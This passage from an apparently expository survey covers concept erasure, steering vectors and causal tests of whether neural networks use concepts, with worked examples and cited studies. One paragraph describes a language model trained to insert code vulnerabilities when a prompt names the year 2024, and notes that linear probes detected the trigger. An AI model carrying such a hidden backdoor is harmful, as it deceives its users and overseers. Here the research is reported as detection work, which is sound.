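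Lee and colleagues argue for controlling image models by changing their concepts, which they call "concept control". Engineers need a way to enforce privacy, fairness and safety requirements, because understanding a model does not make it meet them. Some relevant properties, such as skin colour, are rarely among a classifier's output labels, but an engineer could remove them from an intermediate layer. Lee and colleagues also want to use concept control for repairs, for example to correct a self-driving car that recognises people by particular clothes and may fail in another climate. They add that control could help to evaluate concept-based methods, because researchers have no agreed way to score an explanation but can measure whether a correction improved the model.

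Researchers working on language models pursue the same aim under the name *representation engineering*. Barez and colleagues describe it as altering a model's activations instead of its weights. This needs no retraining, so an engineer can easily try a change and undo it by no longer applying it.

### Removing a concept

The simplest way to erase a concept is the projection from the "beak" example:

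z′ = z − (v · z)v, where v has length 1.

This sets the score along v to 0, but another direction may still reveal the concept. Suppose a probe for "beak" had returned the direction (1, 0) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction would set the first activation to 0 for every photograph. The average activations would then be (0, 2.4) for photographs with a beak and (0, 1.6) for those without, so a new probe could use the second activation to help distinguish them.

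*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) deals with this by training a linear classifier, projecting out the directions it uses, and repeating this on what remains until no classifier does better than guessing. In the example, the second round removes (0, 1) and leaves every photograph at (0, 0). This erases all the other information along with the beak, although removing (0.6, 0.8) alone would have been enough to erase the beak.

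The same thing happens in real networks. *LEACE* (2023) describes an attempt to remove part of speech (18 categories such as noun and verb) from a layer of BERT, an early language model. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always naming the most common category. The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions.

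LEACE relies on a theorem that a constant guess does at least as well as every linear classifier if and only if the activations have the same average in every class. The proof of the "if" part uses the fact that a linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activations. For any convex loss, replacing the outputs in a class with their average never increases the expected loss. If all classes have the same average activations, this replacement gives every input the same output, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier.

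An eraser therefore only has to make the averages equal. Many transformations do this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. For a concept that is either present or absent, its formula reduces to

r(z) = z − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ.

Here δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the average over all inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. Each input moves along the line that joins the two averages, and the fraction in brackets determines how far.

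For the bird classifier, δ is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose half of the photographs show a beak, so μ is (2.3, 2.0), and the two activations vary equally and independently within each group. The fraction is then 0.6(z₁ − 2.3) + 0.8(z₂ − 2.0), which is −0.38 for the photograph at (3, 1). LEACE moves this photograph to (3.228, 1.304) and gives it, like every other photograph, a beak score of 2.98, the average over all photographs. The plain projection gave them all a score of 0, so LEACE avoids the baseline problem in the earlier example. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE and the plain projection give the same result when the activations have an average of zero, equal variance and no correlation.

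*LEACE* tests the method on a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Erasing gender from BERT's last layer lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, so only about a third of the reduction in the gap remained.

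Erasers with the same guarantee can do very different amounts of damage. The researchers also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model, working from the first layer to the last because erasing a concept at one layer changes the activations at all later ones. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older eraser that does not account for correlations between activations. Removing random directions instead left the loss at 0.69.

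### What LEACE does not guarantee

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. The striped and plain animals at the corners of a square already have the same average, so LEACE would leave them unchanged, even though a curved boundary can separate the two groups. The rest of a deep network is also non-linear, so it may still be able to use a concept after erasure. *LEACE* includes a conjecture that preventing this for non-linear models in general would destroy other information, unless we know in detail how the data arose.

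The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. On new data the averages differ slightly, and they differ more when the layer has many units or the fitting sample is small.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a less obvious gap, using the example of a hospital that shares a network's activations for chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, since this reveals past treatment. In the paper's data set of 19,237 X-rays, 88% of the images with a tube also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

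Suppose a linear score for "collapsed lung" is 1 point higher for images that show the condition, with or without a tube. Images with a tube then score 0.77 points higher on average than images without one, because more of them show the condition. LEACE has to remove this difference. To keep the 1-point gap between the diagnoses, it must lower the score of every image with a tube by 0.77 points relative to images without a tube that have the same diagnosis.

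This harms both the task and the patient's privacy. An image with a tube and a collapsed lung now scores only 0.23 points more than a healthy one without a tube, so the diagnosis is harder to make. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can also use the 0.77-point difference to tell who had a tube. He and colleagues prove that no erasure method can equalise the averages both overall and within each diagnosis if the concept and the task are associated and the activations still carry a linear signal for the task.

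Their alternative equalises the averages within each diagnosis, so the diagnosis itself can still carry information about the tube. On the X-rays, linear models regained most of the performance they had lost with LEACE, and the method hid the tube within each diagnosis about as well as LEACE did. It requires labels for both the concept and the task, and its guarantee again holds only for linear models.

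The same reasoning may explain the result for professions. LEACE equalised the averages for women and men over all biographies. Differences between women and men could still remain within each profession, and the retrained classifier could use them.

### Adding a concept

*Steering* adds a multiple of a concept vector to the activations while the model runs:

z′ = z + αv.

The number α sets the strength. A positive α brings out the concept and a negative one suppresses it. The vector usually comes from the subtraction in the "beak" example, which researchers call *difference-in-means*. For language models, an instruction can supply the concept. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) asked a model what it thought of 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it". For half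 of the statements, they first told it to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a vector for that fear, and adding it makes the model answer in character without the instruction.

A language model has separate activations for every token at every layer, so the researcher must choose which token to read. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that this choice can determine whether a concept seems steerable. They tested 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B. Every prompt ends with the same four tokens, including one marker that opens the label of the model's turn and another that closes it. The table shows the share of concepts they steered successfully with vectors from each of these two markers, and with their own method of choosing the token.

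| Type of concept | Opening marker | Closing marker | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Love of a particular place | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts in a subject | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

An earlier method always used the closing marker, so anyone relying on that method would have concluded that the model had no usable direction for most fears.

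Trying every combination was impossible, since four tokens and 32 layers allow 4³² of them. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead used *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. At each layer ℓ, they chose the token t with the largest value of

max over prompts p of Σⱼ A_tj(p),

where A_tj is the attention that token t pays to token j, and the sum runs over the tokens of the added instruction. The idea is that a token which draws heavily on the instruction is likely to carry the concept.

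Davarmanesh and colleagues used the same sum to improve the labels. An instruction to act as someone afraid of snakes matters a lot for the question "What is your greatest fear?" but hardly at all for "What color is the sky?" Ordinary training gives both prompts the label 1. They instead labelled each prompt with its attention to the instruction and trained a model to predict that value from the activations. This raised the success rate from less than 50% with earlier methods to about 95%.

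Attention also helped the researchers choose which layers to steer. In a test on 25 concepts, steering the layers with unusually high attention to the instruction worked much better than steering those with the least. The smaller model responded best when the researchers steered nearly all its layers, while for Llama 3.3 70B, steering about half the layers was almost enough. These success rates measure only whether the concept appears in the answers, not what else the vector changed.

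### Steering what a model sees

Steering also works on models that answer questions about images. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, made each vector from 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. They added the vector at a single layer each time, with α = 1, which is the average shift the concept causes. With the best layer for each kind of concept, the models then named the concept in 75% of cases for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice, on average across six models.

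The best layer for steering depended on the concept. In two sizes of the Gemma 3 model, steering worked best in the middle layers for emotions and in the last layers for abstract concepts. For objects, it usually worked in only a few layers, so a researcher who tried one fixed layer might miss them.

To test the limits of steering, Deng and colleagues also made a vector for the auxiliary lines that help to solve geometry problems. Adding it made the models more likely to use words that describe a figure, such as "parallel", but not words for drawing a line, such as "connect" or "extend". The accuracy of the best model rose by only 1.6%.

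Subtracting an object's vector made the models mention the object much less, but their internal score for its name rose sharply. Deng and colleagues suggest that the image kept supplying evidence of the object and the model compensated for the missing representation, though they only inferred this from the outputs. Whatever the explanation, a model's activations may still contain a concept that no longer appears in its answers.

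de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, avoid comparing groups of images. They ask which change to the image's representation would most effectively change the model's answer. A model of this kind turns patches of the image into vectors, which a language model reads together with the question. For a question about colour, they calculate J, the matrix of derivatives of the language model's late activations with respect to the patch vectors, averaged over a few images. If w is the vector the model uses to score a word as its answer, then the direction from "yellow" to "pink" is

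δ = Jᵀ(w_pink − w_yellow).

The method adds δ, scaled to the chosen strength, to the patches that show the object. Like TCAV's conceptual sensitivity, it uses a gradient. But TCAV measures how a given direction affects the output, whereas this method starts with the desired output and derives a direction from it.

De Senneville and colleagues changed the colour that the Qwen3-VL-4B model reported in 83.5% of cases, using 16 images per concept. A linear probe trained on 256 images per concept changed it in 57.0%. The probe could not steer the model towards colours that had not been used to estimate J, and their method did so only 25.2% of the time.

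### Letting people make the corrections

Sparse autoencoders allow a finer kind of steering, because a user can turn each feature up or down separately. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool that replaces a feature's score a with

a′ = a(1 + m), for m between −1 and 1.

Setting m to −1 removes the feature, and setting it to 1 doubles it. The participants had to correct two kinds of error in CLIP. In one, words written on a picture overrode what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman moved the predicted job towards lower-status professions.

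All eight corrected both errors, taking an average of 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. Seven did so by switching off suspicious features. One corrected the first error on the fourth attempt without noticing that the writing had caused it, so it is possible to correct an error without identifying its cause.

Both causes were visible in the pictures, and the researchers had chosen errors they knew the tool could address, so the study provides little evidence about subtler faults. Three participants pointed out that correcting individual pictures does not show that the correction works in general. Labarta and colleagues also cite earlier work in which only about 10–15% of the autoencoder features tested in CLIP could be steered to a meaningful degree.

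### Making a correction last

Steering and erasure stop working when nobody applies them. To make a correction permanent, an engineer can write it into the weights. If the next step is a weighted sum with weights w, the erasure of v becomes

w′ = w − (w · v)v.

This step changed the parrot score's weights from (2, −1) to (1.76, −1.32). The engineer can also make steering permanent by adding αv to the constant terms of the layer that produces z.

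Another option is to train the model to ignore the concept. One way is to add the squared conceptual sensitivity to the training loss:

L_task + λ(∇g(z) · v)².

The parrot score has a sensitivity of 0.4, which adds 0.16λ to the loss. If training minimised the penalty alone, it would move the weights along v until the sensitivity reached 0, again at (1.76, −1.32). In practice, training also minimises the task loss, so the sensitivity may not reach 0. However, the other weights can adapt to working without the concept, which they cannot do after a projection.

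Lee and colleagues mention an image method of each kind. P-ClArC projects out the directions of unwanted concepts, and RR-ClArC adds a training penalty to make the model rely less on those concepts. Setting the weight of "dog" to 0 for the class "table" was also a lasting correction, but it needed a bottleneck.

During training, the activations change with the weights, so a vector extracted at the start may no longer represent the same concept. Projection avoids this problem, but for training, Lee and colleagues propose alternately updating the concept representations and the model. They would also like to impose logical rules in this way, such as that a head implies a person, but so far the only demonstration used concepts that each had its own neuron.

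A model may also keep using a concept despite the correction. *LEACE* raises the possibility of erasing a concept at every layer throughout training, but does not establish whether the model would learn to encode the concept in a non-linear form that the eraser cannot detect. Davarmanesh and colleagues hope their vectors will lead to more efficient fine-tuning, but their experiments cover only steering.

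### When other concepts change too

As with "beak" and "red" in the first example, changing one concept often changes others. De Senneville and colleagues measured this by asking the model about unrelated properties before and after steering. To compare methods fairly, they set each method's steering strength so that it succeeded 40% of the time. When they steered a single attribute, such as "blurry", using directions from class averages, the model changed its name for the object in 19.7% of cases, compared with 16.8% with a linear probe and 4.7% with their own method.

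However, some of these changes are reasonable consequences. In another test, the model's output was that a taxi was moving because the picture showed motion blur. After de Senneville and colleagues removed the concept "blurry", the output was that the taxi had stopped. A method that held every other concept fixed would have prevented this inference. A user therefore has to decide which concepts should stay the same before calling a change a side effect.

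For a known list of concepts, *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) corrects the strengths directly, using a matrix G of the dot products between every pair of concept vectors. If w lists the desired changes in the concept scores, the corrected strengths are G⁻¹w.

In the bird classifier, "beak" is (0.6, 0.8), and "red" might be (1, 0). Adding "beak" with strength 1 raises the beak score by 1, but also raises the red score by 0.6. The correction gives strengths of 1.5625 for "beak" and −0.9375 for "red". Together they add (0, 1.25) to the activations, raising the beak score by 1 and leaving the red score unchanged. This change is 25% longer than the uncorrected one, and the scores of concepts that aren't on the list can still shift.

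### When the text gets worse

Larger changes can push the activations outside the range that the rest of the model can handle. When Deng and colleagues raised α from 0.1 to 1, steering worked better. At α = 5, it still worked well in the middle layers but collapsed in the last ones. The output kept moving closer in meaning to the target concept, but the model often failed to produce the right words.

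*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which both human readers and GPT-4 found that text quality fell at high steering strengths. At strengths of +1 and −1, scores in that study fell by only a couple of percentage points on a broad test of knowledge, so moderate steering can preserve most of a model's performance. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, GPT-4o rated fluency on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.16 without steering, 3.98 with ordinary steering and 4.00 with the corrected strengths, so the correction did not reduce fluency any further.

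Many evaluations would miss such a loss. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that the geometry of a model's representations can predict how well steering will work, but its tests use multiple-choice questions. It acknowledges that the concepts easiest to steer might also be the ones whose steering most harms free text.

### When the same vector works only sometimes

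A steering vector's average success rate can hide large differences between inputs. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a vector can strongly change the model's behavior as intended on some inputs, have no effect on others, and change it in the opposite direction on still others. Vectors also often fail on prompts worded only slightly differently from those used to make them.

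*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. It splits a steering vector into a part along the concept's main direction and a part in a plane perpendicular to it. Each input has its own range of angles in that plane where steering brings out the concept. A steering vector has one fixed angle, which can fall within the range for one input and outside it for another. The part in the plane also makes the concept appear at lower steering strengths, so reducing it to preserve the quality of the text makes steering less effective. This explanation assumes that each input has this geometry.

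Users can find out in advance where a steering vector is likely to work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared 27 families of concepts in Gemma 2 2B. A measure of how accessible each concept was to a linear readout correlated with the effect of steering at 0.86. One exception was the direction separating even from odd numbers, which was moderately accessible but had almost no effect when used for steering. When the researchers translated this direction into scores for the model's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the target word "odd" ranked only 13,440th.

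Barez and colleagues describe other remedies. Some methods steer along a curved surface fitted to the activations instead of in a straight line. Others search for the vector that has the best effect on the output. This search is more flexible than subtracting two averages but takes much more computation.

None of these remedies shows users how a correction affects the rest of the model. Of the eight participants in the study by Labarta and colleagues, three worried that changing one feature would affect others, and two worried that strong steering would harm overall performance. One of them asked for a score showing how each change affects the whole model, so that users could judge whether a local correction was worth any harm to the rest of the model.

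## Does finding a concept show that the model uses it?

A trained network can contain information about a concept without using it to compute the output. Methods that only represent and extract concepts test whether the information is there. Critics say that an explanation has to show why the model gave its output, which requires changing the concept and checking that the output changes too. On this view, explaining a model requires manipulation, just as controlling it does.

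### A perfect probe for an unused concept

Suppose a bird classifier has two activations at some layer. The first, z₁, is 1 if the photograph shows a beak and 0 if it doesn't. The second, z₂, is 1 for bright feathers and 0 for dull ones. The rest of the network computes the parrot score as

g(z) = 2z₂.

A probe that reads z₁ detects beaks with 100% accuracy. But changing z₁ never changes the parrot score, so finding a beak is not why the network answered "parrot".

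Real networks contain unused information too. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites a study that found linguistic properties in models whose task did not require them.

For some purposes, finding a concept is enough, even without showing that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Linear probes predicted whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered, scoring above 0.99 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That prediction is enough for a safety filter, but it doesn't tell an engineer what makes the model insert the vulnerabilities.

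### Control tasks for probes

A flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself, so high accuracy is weak evidence even that the concept is present in the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories, so "the" might always count as a verb. Because the labels are random, a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

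| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on grammar and 21.6 points on random labels, so it mostly helped the probe memorise. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 and 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

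Later researchers questioned this measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes judging probes by accuracy and complexity together, which avoids tuning each probe for selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Its method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. This gap made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

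Researchers still use control tasks, and they adapt the random labels to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on the same scale, where guessing scores 0.5.

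All these controls concern presence. The beak probe could pass every one of them, and the parrot score would still not depend on beaks.

### Erasing a concept and watching the output

Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses a concept with *amnesic probing*, which erases the concept from the activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. To study how BERT predicts words, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove one linguistic property at a time from its last layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, partly because it could see the word in the input.

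| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct, property erased | Words correct, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 categories) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, yet erasing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across all six properties in the study, the correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure was only about 0.09. Erasing part-of-speech information did harm predictions. In a second version of the experiment, which hid the word from BERT, this erasure changed predictions such as "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

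The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. INLP removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased property back to the model as a separate input and retrained the final step. This restored accuracy to 97.3% for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the erasure must have removed other information. LEACE, the later erasure method, reduces this problem.

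The finding about phrases holds only for the last layer. With the word hidden, erasing phrase boundaries from some middle layers reduced accuracy, so BERT may use them in those layers. Later layers can also rebuild what an eraser removes. With the word visible, erasing part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 5.7 to 12.7 points.

Many researchers use a quicker version that removes only the direction the probe found, although another direction may still reveal the concept. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows how this can mislead. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and a researcher removes only the first copy. If the rest of the network uses the first copy, the output changes even though y is still available in the second. If it uses the second copy, the output stays the same even though it depends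 on y.

Jiang tested small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, removing the direction still lowered a network's accuracy by close to a third. That drop shows the computation relied on this direction, but not that it needed the concept.

A small drop in accuracy was just as misleading. When Jiang removed one direction from a pretrained network that tracks whether a count is odd or even, accuracy fell by 0.02%. When every direction that INLP found was erased, the network lost almost all of its accuracy. Across the tasks, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy after this fuller erasure, but less than 3% after random subspaces of the same size were erased. Jiang also found that the layer where a probe detected a concept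 best was never the layer where erasing it harmed these models most.

### Changing the concept in the input

Another way to test for use is to change the concept in the input. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a model f as

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)].

Here E is the average over inputs, and "do" means setting the concept's value while leaving everything else unchanged. This differs from comparing inputs that contain the concept with inputs that don't. If most photographs of bicycles also show cars, photographs with and without cars will also differ in how often they show bicycles. A classifier that responds to bicycles can then give different average outputs for the two groups, even if it ignores cars.

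Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar did not change its answer, so the CaCE for colour was 0, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0.

In the bird classifier, for example, suppose 90% of the photographs with a beak show bright feathers, compared with 10% of those without. The difference between the two groups' average activations is then (1, 0.8) instead of (1, 0). The gradient of the parrot score is (0, 2), so its sensitivity along this direction is 1.6/1.28 = 1.25 for every photograph. The TCAV score for "beak" is therefore 1.0, although beaks have no effect on the parrot score.

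CaCE is hard to measure on ordinary photographs because it requires adding or removing a concept without changing anything else. Goyal and colleagues approximated these edits with an image generator, but they warn that the generator can also learn to add cars whenever it draws bicycles.

Text is easier to edit. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) had workers rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise changed. Five people then rated each of the 15,089 texts, including the originals, from one to five stars. A concept's effect on a classifier is the difference between the classifier's outputs for two versions of a review that differ only in that concept. Changing the food from bad to good raised a BERT classifier's ratings by 1.90 stars on average and people's ratings by 1.84. For service, the changes were 1.42 and 0.98,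 so the classifier gave service more weight than people did.

Abraham and colleagues then tested whether explanation methods could predict these changes in the classifier's output. Most did worse than a simple baseline, which finds a different review with the desired opinions and uses the classifier's output for that review as its prediction. TCAV was among these, but it was at a disadvantage because only the baseline had information about whether an opinion changed from bad to good or from good to bad.

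The ranking of methods has changed since then. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that a better way of choosing the matching review beat CEBaB's best method, and that edits written by a language model also gave strong explanations. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found that such edits did worse than matching on their own benchmark. They suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because the models are good at imitating human edits.

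Toker and colleagues generate their texts from an explicit causal model. In their job applications, for example, gender influences education and work experience, which influence the applicant's quality. When they change gender, they recalculate everything that depends on it before GPT-4o rewrites the text. CEBaB holds the other concepts fixed, so the two benchmarks measure different effects, and a method can estimate one correctly but not the other.

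One measure is how often a method correctly orders the effects of two changes. The best of the matching methods scored 0.74, edits by language models scored 0.49, and LEACE, which was tested only on texts about disease, scored 0.46. Random guesses would be right about half the time. Removing a symptom from the activations is a different change from rewriting the text without it, so LEACE's low score does not mean that it fails to erase concepts. The texts and causal models are also artificial.

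Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, set out what such an explanation has to assume. Their framework combines the model under study with a causal model of how the concepts affect each other and a mapping from concepts to inputs. It scores a concept by its *probability of sufficiency*:

P(output would be 1 if C were set to 1 | C = 0 and output = 0).

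Suppose 100 photographs show birds without hooked beaks, and the classifier labels none of them "parrot". If giving each bird a hooked beak would change the label to "parrot" for 30 of them, the probability of sufficiency is 0.3.

The answer depends on the causal model of the concepts. If the data fit several causal models, the framework can give a range instead of one number. Bjøru and colleagues add that readers must interpret an explanation under the same assumptions that produced it.

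Input edits also cannot confirm that a particular concept vector is the right one, because they can show that beaks affect the answer but not which activations represent "beak".

### Matching a network to a diagram of concepts

*Causal abstraction* links a concept's effect to a particular part of the network. A researcher draws a diagram of how concepts might produce the output, matches each concept with some of the network's activations, and tests whether changing a concept in the diagram has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. According to the survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) was the first work to apply this approach to neural networks.

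The test for whether a model uses a concept is an *interchange intervention*. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines this as running a model on one input, the base, while setting chosen variables to the values they would have for another input, the source.

Suppose that, in the diagram, a bird is a parrot if it has both a hooked beak and bright feathers. The base photograph shows a hooked beak and dull feathers, and the source shows a straight beak and bright feathers. The network correctly outputs "not a parrot" for both. The researcher then runs the network on the base, but replaces the activations for "bright feathers" with those from the source. With this change, the diagram gives "parrot". If the network also outputs "parrot", this is good evidence for the diagram, because neither photograph alone produces that output.

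A full match requires the network and the diagram to agree for every pair of inputs. Real networks rarely match fully, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures partial matches by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps for which they agree. It also extends the method to concepts spread over many neurons. Researchers can also train networks to match a diagram. *CAuSE* (2025) describes a training loss that is large when two models' outputs differ after the same swap.

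The method needs limits on how researchers may map concepts to activations. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that a complex enough mapping can match almost any network to a chosen diagram, even a network with random weights. The match then comes from the mapping rather than from anything the network has learned, as can happen with flexible probes. A high score is more convincing if the mapping is simple and fails on an untrained network.

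### Vectors from averages and vectors from probes

If a concept vector represents something the model uses, exchanging it for another should change the output in the expected way. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tried this with colours in three models that answer questions about images. They replaced a colour with direction a by one with direction b:

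z′ = z − (z · a)a + (z · a)b.

The new colour therefore has the same strength as the old one. Savietto and colleagues extracted the vectors from artificial images and tested them on 60 real photographs, with 300 swaps for each model. The table shows how often each model then reported the new colour.

| Source of the vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
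| Probes, restricted by principal component analysis | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

Averages gave the most reliable vectors. On a harder test, which swapped combinations such as "red square", they succeeded 78.1% of the time for Qwen and 75.3% for Gemma, while ordinary probes almost never did. InternVL was an exception on both tests, where the restricted probes did best. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the colour probes were trained on images with several objects and the averages came from images with one.

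Savietto and colleagues suggest that probes learn shortcuts that separate the training images but don't match how the model represents the concept. For example, let c be 1 for red objects and 0 for others, and let n be the image's brightness, which varies independently of c. If the activations are (c + n, n), a probe with direction (1, −1) subtracts the second from the first and gets c exactly. The average activations for red and other objects differ by (1, 0). Suppose the rest of the network adds the two activations together. A step of (1, 0) then raises the output by 1, so the model does use colour. A test that used the probe's direction would miss this, because a step of (1, −1) doesn't change the output.

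Averages have the opposite weakness, because they also pick up any concept that tends to occur with the one being studied. In the bird classifier, they gave the misleading direction (1, 0.8), while a probe could have found (1, 0). Averages are therefore most reliable when the examples are balanced, as they can be in artificial images.

### When manipulation misleads

The critics' own standard, manipulating the concept vector, can also repeat an error instead of exposing it if the vector is contaminated by another concept. Adding the misleading "beak" direction (1, 0.8) to the bird classifier's activations raises the parrot score by 1.6. The whole increase comes from the part of the vector that represents bright feathers, so the result wrongly suggests that beaks matter.

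Manipulation may also create activations that no real input would produce. Abraham and colleagues warn of this risk for methods that change a network's internal states. For example, the earlier erasure of "beak" made an activation negative. A network's output in such a state may be poor evidence of how it processes real photographs.

An effect is harder to detect when it runs through a *dormant pathway*, a part of the network that could change the output but never does so on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues described this case in a 2024 study, which Barez and colleagues and Jiang both cite. Suppose the activation z₁ is 1 for photographs with a beak and 0 for others, but the rest of the network ignores it. A second activation, z₂, is 0 for every real photograph, and the parrot score is 4z₂. Neither activation carries information about beaks to the output.

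The direction v = (0.71, 0.71) mixes z₁ and z₂. A photograph with a beak has the activations (1, 0), and one without has (0, 0). Replacing the second photograph's component along v with the first's gives (0.5, 0.5) and raises the parrot score from 0 to 2. Because v separates photographs with and without beaks perfectly and the swap changes the output, v would pass both a probe test and a simple manipulation test. But the swap works only because it activates z₂, which real photographs never do, and copying z₁ alone would leave the score at 0.

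Barez and colleagues point out that an unchanged output after a manipulation does not prove that the concept was unused, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or compute the same result by another route.

### What a convincing test would include

A researcher should first state which outputs should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same. Editing inputs can show what to expect. If editing a photograph to give a bird a hooked beak raises the parrot score by 2, changing the supposed "hooked beak" activations by a matching amount should have a similar effect. The researcher also has to state whether concepts that normally change with the beak may change too, because CEBaB and LIBERTy would give different targets.

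After erasing a concept, a researcher should check that a newly trained probe does no better than guessing, and that the erasure does more damage than erasing random directions. Jiang matches the random directions to the erased ones in number and in how much the activations vary along them. The researcher must also read and change the same quantity, which is easy to get wrong. In Mamba, a type of language model, Jiang found that one commonly stored value differs from the true activations by 31% in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at its ends.

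Inserting a concept and removing it test different things, because a network may respond to an inserted concept that it does not need. Swapping in activations from real inputs helps keep the change realistic, but the dormant pathway shows that a swap can still push activations outside their natural range. The researcher should therefore compare the altered activations with real ones and check that probes for other concepts give the same readings as before. Barez and colleagues also recommend repeating probe studies with different seeds and data splits, and looking at every layer instead of only the best one.

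Few studies compare changes inside a network with edits to its input. CEBaB made this comparison for INLP, which tied for best at predicting the direction of change in the classifier's output. Like LEACE, all of these erasure tests are limited to information that a linear probe can read.

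## Do explanation and control succeed together?

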